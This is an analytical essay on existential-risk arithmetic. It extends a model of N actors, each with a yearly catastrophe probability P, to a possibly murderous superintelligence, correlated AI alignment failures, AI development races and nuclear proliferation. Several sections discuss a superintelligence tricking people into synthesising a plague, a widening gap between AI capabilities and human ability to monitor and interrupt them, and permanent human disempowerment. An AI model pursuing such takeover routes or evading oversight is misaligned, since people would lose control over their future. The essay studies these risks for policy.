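Differences between actors have a tiny effect on the median when P is small. If half of the 3,000 actors have a P of zero and the other half have a P of two in a million, the median is about an hour lower than it would be with equal actors. If one actor carries the whole group's risk of 0.3 per cent a year and the other 2,999 are harmless, the median is about four months lower. The conversion works so well because, with P this low, it hardly matters how a known total is divided among the actors.

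Uncertainty about P can lengthen survival even when the actors don't all share one unknown value. Suppose each of the 3,000 actors has a one in 10,000 chance of being reckless. A reckless actor has a P of 1 per cent a year for life, and the others have a P of zero. The mean P is still one in a million, and the risk in the first year is still 0.3 per cent. But there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the actors is reckless, in which case the group never causes a catastrophe. The chance of survival therefore never falls to one half, so there is no median lifetime. The risk over a century is about 17 per cent, compared with 26 per cent when every actor has a P of exactly one in a million.

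For the same average P, variation between actors makes survival more likely over any period longer than a year, because the average of (1 − P)^y over the possible values of P is larger than (1 − average P)^y. Each year without a catastrophe is also evidence that the group contains no reckless actors, so the hazard rate falls over time. Both effects depend on P being a lasting trait and on the group staying the same. If new actors replace those who retire, each replacement might be reckless, and much of the benefit disappears. If everyone's P changes at random from year to year, only the average P matters.

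This matters for the newcomer because nobody knows what P a superintelligence would have. If it has a 90 per cent chance of being permanently harmless and a 10 per cent chance of being murderous, with a P of 5 per cent a year, its mean P is 0.5 per cent a year. Using that mean in the formula cuts the median of the 3,000-actor world from 231 years to about 87. The correct calculation gives about 196 years, a loss of 35 years instead of 144.

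The single figure exaggerates the loss, but the 196-year figure isn't very informative either, because it describes neither of the two possible worlds, one with a median of 231 years and the other with a median of 13. The risk over the next 50 years is easier to interpret. It rises from about 14 per cent to about 22, mostly because of the one-in-ten chance that the machine is murderous. A developer who could find out which kind of machine it was before connecting it to anything could avoid nearly all of that increase.

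### Succeeding where others fail

The conversion accounts for actors who are more likely to end civilisation, but not for actors who could do so in circumstances where others could not.

P combines the chance that an actor makes an attempt (or a serious mistake) with the chance that civilisation ends as a result. A biologist and a superintelligence could therefore have the same P even if the biologist is fairly likely to release a microbe that would probably die out, while the superintelligence is very unlikely to attack but almost certain to succeed if it did. Each counts as one actor in the formula, but they would stop being interchangeable if defences improved, because their P would change by different amounts.

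Suppose the usual 3,000 biologists and a newcomer each have a P of one in a million. New vaccines and surveillance then stop 99 in every 100 catastrophes the biologists would have caused, but none that the newcomer would cause. The biologists' combined hazard falls from 0.3 per cent a year to 0.003 per cent, and the median lifetime without the newcomer rises from 231 years to about 23,000. Adding the newcomer now shortens the median by about 745 years, compared with 28 days before the defences.

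If the combined hazard of the other actors falls to a hundredth of its previous level while the newcomer's stays at one in a million a year, the newcomer shortens civilisation's expected lifetime by nearly 10,000 times as much. This is because the loss is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the others' combined hazard. The newcomer's share of the total hazard rises from 1 in 3,001 to 1 in 31. The chance of catastrophe it adds within a century rises much less, from 7.4 in 100,000 to almost 10 in 100,000.

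The defences are worth having, since the world is far safer with them and the newcomer than it was with neither. But Sotos puts biotechnology first because it leaves so little risk for a superintelligence to add, and that reason weakens as the defences succeed. A government that built them would therefore have less reason to treat the superintelligence as a minor matter.

Sotos partly anticipates this. A superintelligence might invent new peripheral systems, he writes, but it would have no need to if humans had left the existing ones ready for use. This reply doesn't cover a world where humans have protected themselves, in which a superintelligence could still invent new systems. His chart of threats lists "new inventions" only once a malevolent superintelligence exists. He also argues that people equipped with savant software will duplicate or foreshadow every threat from a superintelligence,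 but he limits this claim to "a given peripheral system", which leaves out any system that only the superintelligence could devise.

It is less clear whether real defences would stop people but fail against a machine. Some should work equally well against both. Physical distancing, which Sotos credits with a powerful effect during the covid-19 pandemic, hinders any microbe that spreads through close contact, whoever designed it. He also lists microbes that would have been much harder to handle, such as one that travels between continents on the wind, or one that leaves people feeling well and contagious for years before it kills them. Defenders must prepare for every possibility an attacker could choose, and their defences, unlike weapons, must be safe for the people they protect. Sotos gives these as reasons to expect attackers to stay ahead of defenders in general, and they are also reasons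 to expect that a much better designer would find gaps in defences that had held against everyone else.

A capable newcomer can also add risk without attacking anyone, by equipping others to attack. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, models one such case. It supposes that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also enables them to plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which the report estimates would add 12,000 expected deaths a year.

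All the added risk in this example comes through people, so the AI needs no P of its own. The harm is also far smaller than the end of civilisation, since 12,000 expected deaths a year at those probabilities implies about 1.4 million deaths in an average epidemic. But enabling other people adds risk in the same way in Sotos's model. If a newcomer with an ordinary P gives 300 other people the means to end civilisation, the median lifetime of the 3,000-actor world falls by about 21 years, compared with 28 days if the newcomer is counted alone. Counting a superintelligence as only one addition to N therefore assumes that it does not share its abilities.

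### Collapse, extinction and loss of control

The most extreme inequality is between actors who can bring down a civilisation and an actor who could also kill the survivors. Cooper (2013) suggested in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* that astronomers see no sign of other civilisations because each one destroys itself soon after reaching the space age, when some individual designs a pathogen to kill everyone. But each attack in his model kills only about half the population, so near-extinction takes many attacks.

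A population of eight billion has to halve 21 times to fall below 4,000. If only 3,000 people can launch such an attack, each with a P of one in a million, and newly trained people replace any who die, an attack comes every 333 years on average and 21 attacks take about 7,000 years. If nobody replaces the dead, and the attacks kill potential attackers in the same proportion as everyone else, fewer than one of the 3,000 would be left after 12 attacks, with about two million people still alive. Cooper's civilisation doesn't run out of attackers this way because every inhabitant is a potential attacker. Whether many partial catastrophes add up to extinction therefore depends on how widely the capability has spread and whether the survivors keep the laboratories needed to use it.

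In such a world, a newcomer who could kill everyone in a single attack would add far more risk than an ordinary one, even with the same P. In the version where new attackers replace the dead, an ordinary 3,001st actor shortens the average wait for extinction by a little over two years, while one whose single attack kills everyone shortens it by about 26 years. In the version where the attackers run out, this more capable newcomer accounts for practically all the risk of extinction.

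The motives for ending civilisation also differ from the motives for killing everyone. Torres points out that most terrorists and states have goals that require humanity to survive. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating everyone. Eco-anarchists such as Ted Kaczynski want industrial civilisation to collapse but don't want humans to die out, so Torres expects them to prefer pathogens or nuclear weapons to a technology that would leave nobody alive. A negative utilitarian, who thinks morality aims to minimise suffering, might prefer that technology because nobody would be left to suffer. The technology Torres has in mind is self-replicating nanobots, which do not yet exist.

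One actor can therefore count as a different number of ordinary actors for each endpoint, so a single value of N may not describe it. For example, a superintelligence might count as one biologist when the endpoint is collapse and as thousands when it is extinction.

The claim that a machine could kill everyone needs separate support. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that financial collapse, regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically cause extinction. People live far apart in very different conditions, and some might adapt. Anyone predicting extinction has to explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail, even if the machine is superb at designing microbes. That burden of proof applies both to those who think the superintelligence is a special danger and to anyone who counts biologists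 as able to cause extinction.

Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish a third endpoint, permanent human disempowerment, in which people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's future, though they might still live, even comfortably. This could happen without any attack if institutions handed more and more decisions to AI systems until people had no realistic way to take them back. Delegation alone would not be enough, because people who can still replace the systems or revise the arrangement have kept control.

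A molecular biologist with a deadly virus cannot cause disempowerment by AI. The 3,000 biologists therefore do not count as actors for this outcome, and the first AI system able to bring it about is the first actor. The biologists affect this risk only because they might end civilisation beforehand. Sotos remarks in a footnote that the best defence against superintelligence is a civilisation incapable of building one, which is logically true but offers little reassurance.

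### Time and physical means

In reply to the general worry about superior capability, Sotos argues that a very intelligent machine isn't necessarily all-seeing, and that even if it eventually became invulnerable, it need not start out that way. He reads Bostrom as claiming that a superintelligence would foresee and evade every human defence, and considers that belief a dangerous mistake.

His example is a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately thinks of a perfect plan. The plan might require seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, the DNA sequence of every human, or a 5G transmitter every thousand feet across the world. The machine would need time to produce or obtain these things, and people who had prepared could still stop it in the meantime.

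In the model, the newcomer's hazard starts at zero and rises later. Suppose the murderous superintelligence can do nothing for its first ten years and then has a P of 5 per cent a year. In the 3,000-actor world, the median survival time becomes about 22 years instead of 13, so the ten-year delay alone adds about nine years. Most of the delay's value lies in what people do with it, and they could use it only if they noticed that the machine was dangerous while it was still weak.

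The reply also fits awkwardly with the main argument. Sotos maintains that a superintelligence would have several means of ending civilisation as soon as it existed, because humans have already built them. If so, it may be able to use those weapons without delay, and the delay protects people only against weapons it still has to build. Sotos accepts as consistent a scenario of Bostrom's in which a superintelligence designs a plague, then recruits or tricks people into obtaining the supplies and synthesising the microbe. He objects that malevolent humans could do the same thing sooner. But a machine with no body could get hold of physical means in this way, and human helpers would shorten the delay.

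The reply is strongest on tools. Stalin's security apparatus killed a million people in the Soviet Union in 1937 and 1938, and Sotos points out that Stalin could not have done this in Switzerland with the same brain. He wants any new superintelligence to face conditions more like Switzerland's. He cites the decades of American work on controls that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches, which have flaws but have worked so far. By contrast, many systems that supply food, water and energy are connected to the internet without comparable protection. Such controls reduce what any actor can do, human or machine, whatever its P, so they are useful even to someone who rejects his arithmetic.

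He also observes that intellect isn't everything, since snakes have tiny brains and still kill about 100,000 people a year. This is a fair point that intelligence doesn't make anyone invulnerable, but it is less reassuring about who ends up in charge. Killing so many people has never brought snakes close to controlling what humans do, and humans still decide the fate of many kinds of snake.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. How long the delay would last depends on how fast each side of this gap grows, and the gap widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have had plenty of margin. Even a constant gap may already be unsafe. Neither side has an agreed unit of measurement, so nobody can yet calculate the length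 of the delay. A system that doesn't surpass humans at everything could still be hard to stop if enough consequential decisions already depended on it.

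## When actors fail together or respond to one another

Sotos multiplies together the actors' separate chances of getting through a year, which is correct only if they fail independently. Without that assumption, N and P only place the yearly risk within a wide range. In the earlier example, 3,000 people each have a P of one in a million. If all of them would fail in exactly the same years, the risk is one in a million a year and the median lifetime is 693,000 years. If no two would ever fail in the same year, the risk is 3,000 in a million a year and the median lifetime is 231 years. Independent failures give almost the same result as this second case, because with probabilities this small, two of them hardly ever happen in the same year.

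Actors can fail together because they all depend on something faulty. They can also change their behaviour because of one another, and then a newcomer affects the hazard rate through the others as well as directly:

added hazard = newcomer's P + N × average change in the others' P

Sotos's model leaves out the second term, which can easily be larger than the first because it is multiplied by N. If a newcomer makes each of the 3,000 existing actors 0.1 per cent more dangerous, that adds three in a million to the annual risk, three times the newcomer's own P.

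### A flaw that everyone shares

Suppose several AI developers rely on the same method to control their systems, and each has a 10 per cent chance of building a system that ends civilisation. How much risk the second developer adds depends on where that 10 per cent comes from.

Suppose each developer's system has a 10 per cent chance of failing overall. That risk might come from separate mistakes, which would make the failures independent. It might come entirely from doubt about the method, with a 90 per cent chance that it works for everybody and a 10 per cent chance that it works for nobody. Or the chance of failure might be the same for all developers but unknown. For example, there might be a 90 per cent chance that the method is sound and a 10 per cent chance that it is unsound. Each system would then have a 1 per cent chance of failing if the method is sound and a 91 per cent chance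 if it is not.

| Developers | Independent failures | Common but unknown P | Method works for all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 11.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 12.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 18.6% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 67% | 10% |

*Own arithmetic. Each figure is the chance that at least one system ends civilisation.*

The second developer adds 9 percentage points of risk if failures are independent, 1.7 if P is the same for both but unknown, and nothing if the method works for all developers or none. The more correlated their failures are, the more of the total risk comes from the first developer alone.

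In the first two columns, each newcomer adds less risk than the one before. In the middle column, where P is common but unknown, the added risk falls from 10 points to 1.7 and then to about 1, but from the fourth developer onwards it falls more slowly than with independent failures. From about the 27th developer onwards, a newcomer adds more risk in the middle column than it would if failures were independent. By then, the chance that independent failures would have ended civilisation is above 93 per cent, which leaves little risk to add, whereas the middle column still has a 69 per cent chance that nobody has failed.

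Calling one developer "the first" is arbitrary once there are ten of them. If the method works for all or none, any one of the ten could shut down and the risk would still be 10 per cent, so each could truthfully describe its own marginal risk as zero. The risk would fall only if all ten shut down or somebody fixed the flaw, so here it makes more sense to work on the flaw than to reduce the number of developers.

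When failures share a cause, one developer's failure is also evidence about the others' chances. In the middle column, one failure that people survived would raise the probability that the method is unsound from 10 to 91 per cent, and would raise every other developer's chance of failure to about 83 per cent. That would be a very strong reason for all of them to stop. If failures were independent, one failure would not change the estimates for the other developers.

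In this example, a newcomer who uses a completely different method, also with a 10 per cent chance of failure, raises the figure in the last column from 10 per cent to 19. Using different methods makes it more likely that at least one system fails, but also that at least one works, which would be valuable if a working system could protect people from the others.

### When the first system settles the outcome

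Some people expect the first sufficiently powerful AI system to decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose that each developer has an independent 80 per cent chance of building such a system, and that each has only a 10 per cent chance of making it safe. If the first system is safe, it prevents anyone from building a dangerous one later. If it isn't, everybody dies. The probability of catastrophe with N developers is the chance that anyone succeeds in building the system, multiplied by the chance that it is unsafe:

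0.9 × (1 − 0.2^N)

The risk is 72 per cent with one developer, 86.4 per cent with two and 89.28 per cent with three. The third adds less than 3 percentage points, and each later developer adds a fifth as much as the one before. The total cannot exceed 90 per cent, because the first system is safe one time in ten however many developers are trying to build it.

Much of this depends on assuming that a safe first system stops all later ones. If it doesn't, and each developer independently has a 72 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, the overall chance is about 92 per cent with two developers and about 98 per cent with three. The example also assumes that the first developer to arrive is no more or less careful than the others, and that a newcomer doesn't change how carefully the others work. If the third developer's arrival made everyone less careful, so that each system had only a 5 per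 cent chance of being safe, the arrival would add nearly 8 percentage points to the risk instead of 3.

The newcomer could also be more careful than the others. Suppose a third developer has a 50 per cent chance of making its system safe, while the other two remain at 10 per cent, and all three are equally likely to come first. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 86.4 per cent to about 76 per cent, because the newcomer's system, which would be unsafe half the time, sometimes takes the place of one that would be unsafe nine times in ten.

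When two developers are already at work, a newcomer lowers the total risk if its system has more than about a 19 per cent chance of being safe. With only one other developer, it would need better than 40 per cent, because there is more chance that nobody would have built the system without it. This is the usual argument for a careful developer to join a dangerous race, and the arithmetic supports it as long as the newcomer really is more careful and the others don't speed up in response.

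### Conflicts between pairs

Two actors may be dangerous mainly because they might fight each other. N actors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and a newcomer adds N more, one with each actor already there. An eleventh actor therefore adds 10 pairs to the existing 45, and a hundred-and-first adds 100 to the existing 4,950.

If each pair of actors has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of a conflict that ends civilisation, the eleventh actor adds one in 10,000 to the annual hazard rate, and the 101st adds one in 1,000. The added hazard grows in proportion to the number of existing actors, because a new actor could come into conflict with each of them. In Sotos's model, each new actor adds the same hazard.

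Lost lifetime moves in the opposite direction. The eleventh actor shortens the median by about 280 years and the 101st by about 100 days. If w is the yearly chance of a fatal conflict for each pair, the loss is

median lifetime lost = 4 ln 2 / (wN(N² − 1))

which for large N is inversely proportional to the cube of N. Measured by lost lifetime, the newcomer's effect therefore shrinks even faster than in Sotos's model, in a world where each newcomer brings more danger than the last. That is a good reason not to rely on lost lifetime alone.

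Counting every pair of actors overstates the hazard if most pairs are not in conflict. Molecular biologists aren't usually enemies, and most states have only a few serious rivals. If each newcomer gains three rivals regardless of how many actors already exist, it adds three dangerous pairs, and the added hazard is again constant.

### Nuclear deterrence

An additional armed state can also prevent wars. A government considering a nuclear attack has to consider both retaliation and the possibility that nuclear states outside the fight could take advantage of the attacker afterwards. *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war* (Intriligator and Brito, 1981) uses a formal model to examine whether another nuclear state must make nuclear war more likely. In such a model, another nuclear state may lower the chance of deliberate war, but it may also raise the chance of accidental war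 because there are more arsenals to mishandle.

Whether another actor raises or lowers the total risk depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose that five nuclear states each have a 2-in-1,000 chance a year of deliberately starting a nuclear war, or 10 in 1,000 altogether. If the arrival of a sixth makes them all more cautious, so that each of the six has a 1.5-in-1,000 chance, the total falls to 9 in 1,000. If the chance falls only to 1.8 in 1,000 each, the total rises to 10.8. If each arsenal also has a 2-in-1,000 chance a year of causing an accidental war, the total rises from 20 in 1,000 to 21 even in the more favourable case.

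Brito and Intriligator (1996), in *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, argued that to predict the effect of proliferation, a model must predict how much more or less likely each state becomes to start a war, not only the direction of the change. *Arms Races and War Initiation* criticised their related model, about the size of arsenals, for relying on questionable assumptions about when threats can deter a nuclear attack.

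Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker reached a bolder conclusion in 1982, that the chance of a dispute between two states turning nuclear could fall towards zero as nuclear weapons spread to every state. In a simple version of their argument, nuclear states never use their weapons against each other but might use them against states that have none. Among 20 rivals, N of which have nuclear weapons, there are N(20 − N) dangerous pairs, each with one nuclear and one non-nuclear member. The third nuclear state adds 15 dangerous pairs, the eleventh removes one, and the twentieth removes the last 19.

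In this simplified version, newcomers first add risk and later reduce it, so going from two nuclear states to 20 involves a long period in which each newcomer raises the risk. This version also assumes that deterrence between nuclear states never fails. If there is even a small chance of failure, the growing number of pairs of nuclear states adds risk too.

Waltz began the best-known dispute about proliferation with *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He expected the weapons to go on spreading slowly and argued that more might be better. In his view, leaders can easily imagine what a nuclear war would do to their country, so even a possibility of retaliation should deter them, even if they aren't especially wise or well informed.

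The political scientist Scott Sagan replied that leaders depend on the organisations that look after the weapons. Even if fear of retaliation completely restrains a president, someone in his air force may misread a radar screen. According to Sanaei (2021), Sagan considers it difficult to keep an arsenal safe, and points out that even the United States has had mishaps that could have been disastrous. Other pessimists worry that nuclear weapons make their owners more belligerent.

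Optimists answer that accidents are most likely to escalate during a crisis, and that the most dangerous crises tend to occur when leaders try to overturn the status quo after acquiring the weapons. They argue that experience then makes leaders more careful. If they are right, a new nuclear state's P is highest at the beginning and falls later, so a single constant describes it badly. Sanaei reports that studies of nuclear states' behaviour contradict one another, partly because there are so few cases.

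Deliberate and accidental war are also hard to separate, because a state that deliberately starts a limited war may end up in a nuclear one by accident. Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models conventional wars that can become nuclear inadvertently. In the model, conventional forces affect both the balance of power and how long a war lasts, and so how likely an accidental nuclear exchange is.

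None of this transfers easily to Sotos's biologists. Deterrence works on an actor who has something to lose and whom others can identify. It does little to stop someone who wants to die along with everyone else, or to prevent a careful virologist's mistake. Not every nuclear state counts towards N, either. Sotos put the nuclear N at about two, so a state with a small arsenal might make nuclear war more likely without being able to end civilisation itself. It would mainly affect P for the two states that can.

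### Races

Competition can make all the actors more dangerous at once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

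A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then finds the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety slightly improves a team's chance of winning, but makes disaster more likely if it wins. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is

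1 − µ/(en)

or zero if µ is at least as large as en. A single team would have no reason to skimp on safety. All the danger in the model comes from competition, which Sotos's model doesn't contain at all.

The table shows the result for maximum enmity and µ = 2, which makes capability moderately important compared with risk-taking.

| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Each knows only its own | All capabilities public |
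|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

*Own arithmetic from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. Each figure is the probability of disaster.*

More teams mean more danger here, though each new team adds less than the one before. In the first column, once the risk is above zero, adding a team to the existing n raises the probability of disaster by µ/(en(n + 1)). Sotos's formula also has n(n + 1) in the denominator, but it measures lost lifetime. The third team adds 33 percentage points and the eleventh adds about 2.

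Knowledge of teams' capabilities also increases the danger in this model. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it takes very little if the second team is close behind. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't tell when the race is close, so they don't take less care for that reason.

Extra teams generally add danger, but a newcomer makes the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. Under those conditions only weak teams take large risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. At a µ of 1, where capability matters less, the same change raises it from 56 per cent to 72 per cent.

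The result about knowledge does not hold in general. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, noted that the team with the highest score always wins in the earlier model. Their own model has two states, lets luck affect the outcome, and includes a parameter for how decisive a small lead is. When information is public, some pairs of states learn that they are close and cut safety, while others learn that they are far apart and compete less. The second effect is larger unless small leads are highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private. They mention Albert Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

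They also found that a race is more dangerous when the loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. Such a race is closer to the world Sotos describes, where an actor can end civilisation without winning anything.

Models from 2026 deal more directly with the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. (The first author is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, who did not write the 1982 nuclear model.) When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's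 *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a rival's catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar mechanism with illustrative numbers. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research. The baseline version divides a fixed hazard among the labs, so adding labs doesn't change the total risk if they all keep to the same speed. Any increase in risk when a lab joins must therefore come from the labs' behaviour.

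In the model, if one rule set the same pace for all labs to maximise their joint payoff, the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent. A single lab would weigh the same costs and benefits, so it would face the same risk. Two competing labs spend 11 per cent of their computing power on capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe. Three spend 50 per cent and face a 75 per cent chance, and four spend 95 per cent, the most the model permits, and face an 81 per cent chance. The second lab therefore adds about 47 percentage points, the third 22 and the fourth 6. A fifth adds nothing because no lab can go any faster.

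A lab in this model accepts another month's delay only if delaying everyone by a month would lower the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. The first term grows with N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. (The prize's share π falls somewhat as labs join, but not by enough to cancel this.) The required reduction is 5.0 per cent with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four.

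Gan also tries giving every lab a fixed hazard of its own, as Sotos would. Labs may then spend less on capability research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five. The 75 per cent for three labs comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the model's value for a head start so that three racing labs reproduce that scenario's pace. The calculation shows how large the effect of competition could be if catastrophe is that likely, but its percentages are not forecasts.

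Gan's model also casts doubt on the idea that one lab's restraint will spread. According to the University of Chicago account, rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps without winning, where N is the number of labs. That is more than three times with three labs and more than 15 times with five. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. So rivals are less likely to copy a careful lab when there are more labs.

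Firms in these models choose a pace once and keep to it. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms instead watch each other as they advance, and each can stop for good at any time. Pushing the leading technology further risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the extra profit from advancing no longer justifies the risk, even if the rival stands still. Each knows that if it stops there, the other will too. The argument extends to more than two firms if they all see every stop immediately.

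Both firms may keep racing until disaster is certain if each would learn too slowly that the other had stopped, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. Detecting a stop faster usually helps, but at intermediate levels of trust it can at first make things worse, because each firm becomes tempted to wait for the other to stop.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can pause and resume. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Of racing and lasting joint restraint, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger beyond the threshold is low, either can happen when it is intermediate, and only restraint is an equilibrium when it is high. Faster safety progress and greater patience favour restraint. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to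 sustain, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices.

Sotos's model excludes this possibility because it holds P constant. A danger large enough to frighten actors may make them behave more safely, while a smaller one leaves them racing. The two papers also show why openness can help, although Armstrong and colleagues found it harmful. Learning that a rival is equally capable can provoke a firm, but learning that the rival has stopped, or has not secretly pulled ahead, can reassure it.

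A shared technology also makes a race more likely. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI systems whose safety is uncertain. It finds that the more alike firms' technologies are, the more likely a race to the bottom, in which firms release too early to gain an advantage. Some firms instead wait too long, hoping to learn from a rival's experience. So a newcomer with the same flaw as everyone else can add risk by hurrying the others, even though it added none when everyone's behaviour was fixed.

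Evidence that people and firms behave as the models assume is still limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind pushed human participants towards unsafe choices, but this was a laboratory game with no risk of a real catastrophe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on whether these work in the long run.

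### Whether one safe actor can protect everyone

The University of Chicago account also describes a newcomer that helps. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. More generally, a defender who reduces everyone else's P by a fraction f lowers the hazard rate if

f × N × P > the defender's own P

If 3,000 actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, a defender that makes the others 1 per cent less dangerous lowers the annual risk by 30 in a million. Adding that defender would reduce the total risk even if it were 29 times as dangerous as an ordinary actor. With 30,000 actors, the same 1 per cent lowers the risk by 300 in a million. The defender matters more as the number of actors grows, provided its protection works against all of them.

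Whether AI developers could be defenders is central to the debate over having one Western AGI project or several. One argument for a single project compares AI development to drawing balls from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems, which do what their developers intend, and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws, so if humanity can't survive a misaligned system, it should draw as few balls as possible and inspect each one carefully.

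This argument assumes that attackers have the advantage. Its supporters think that if people trying to destroy humanity had the same resources as people trying to protect it, humanity would lose. Human bodies are fragile, and threatening a small number of people might be enough to gain control of the rest. To these supporters, biotechnology and autonomous weapons also seem to favour attackers. An aligned system that arrived three months before a misaligned one would then help little. Most of the defences they expect to work, such as controlling who may use advanced computers, amount to central control of AI development anyway.

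Supporters of having several projects reply that one responsible developer might change the situation for all of them. It could find a reliable way to align powerful systems and share it, show by experiment that standard training produces systems that seek power, or use its own aligned system to test other developers' systems. If there were only one project, it might never make such a discovery, and nobody else would be there to make it.

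The objection is that sharing the solution would give competitors valuable secrets. The argument that a system is aligned might also be so technical that only a few hundred people could check it. This is probably the smaller problem, since customers and regulators already rely on experts to judge the safety of aircraft and medicines.

Suppose each project independently has a 40 per cent chance of producing an aligned system. With one project, the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. With five, it is 99 per cent if a single misaligned system is fatal, and 8 per cent if a single aligned system protects everyone. If all the projects instead use the same method, and it works for all or none, the chance is 60 per cent under either assumption, however many projects there are.

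A compromise view is that a responsible project could protect everyone while AI is not much more capable than people, but might instead add to the risk once superhuman systems can design weapons that end the world. Defenders also need time to manufacture and distribute a vaccine, or to repair the software that runs a power grid, before an attack comes. A three-month lead might be enough for the software but far too short for the vaccine. The three-developer example left out this delay by assuming that a safe system stops all dangerous ones as soon as it exists.

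Several projects also give thieves several targets. If a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the system of a single well-guarded project, and a 33 per cent chance against each of three others, the chance of stealing at least one of the three is about 70 per cent. These figures are invented, and a single project might attract more determined thieves. A stolen copy would add an actor that nobody had counted and that is unlikely to be a defender.

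## The historical record of those who had the power or wanted it

Sotos's P of one in a million is an illustration, and nobody has measured P for anyone able to end civilisation. We have partial evidence from the leaders of nuclear-armed states, who have held immensely destructive weapons for decades, and from the few sects and individuals who have wanted to kill most of humanity. Almost nobody has belonged to both groups, so we can learn little from either about what someone with both the means and the desire would do.

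### How many states built the bomb

Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* lists eight states that had acquired and tested nuclear weapons by 2006. Israel, which has never publicly acknowledged its arsenal, and South Africa, which gave up its arsenal, bring the total to ten.

| Year | Change | States with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | 1 |
| 1949 | Soviet Union (now Russia) | 2 |
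| 1952 | United Kingdom | 3 |
| 1960 | France | 4 |
| 1964 | China | 5 |
| 1967 | Israel | 6 |
| 1974 | India | 7 |
| 1980s | South Africa | 8 |
| About 1990 | South Africa disarms | 7 |
| 1998 | Pakistan | 8 |
| 2006 | North Korea | 9 |
| 2026 | No change | 9 |

*Dates are those of first tests, except for Israel and South Africa.*

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary from SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks the world's armaments. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the usable ones, which fits Sotos's view that only two states could end civilisation. China has around 620 warheads. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as either Russia or the United States. Whether that would make it a third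 state able to end civilisation depends on how many warheads that takes.

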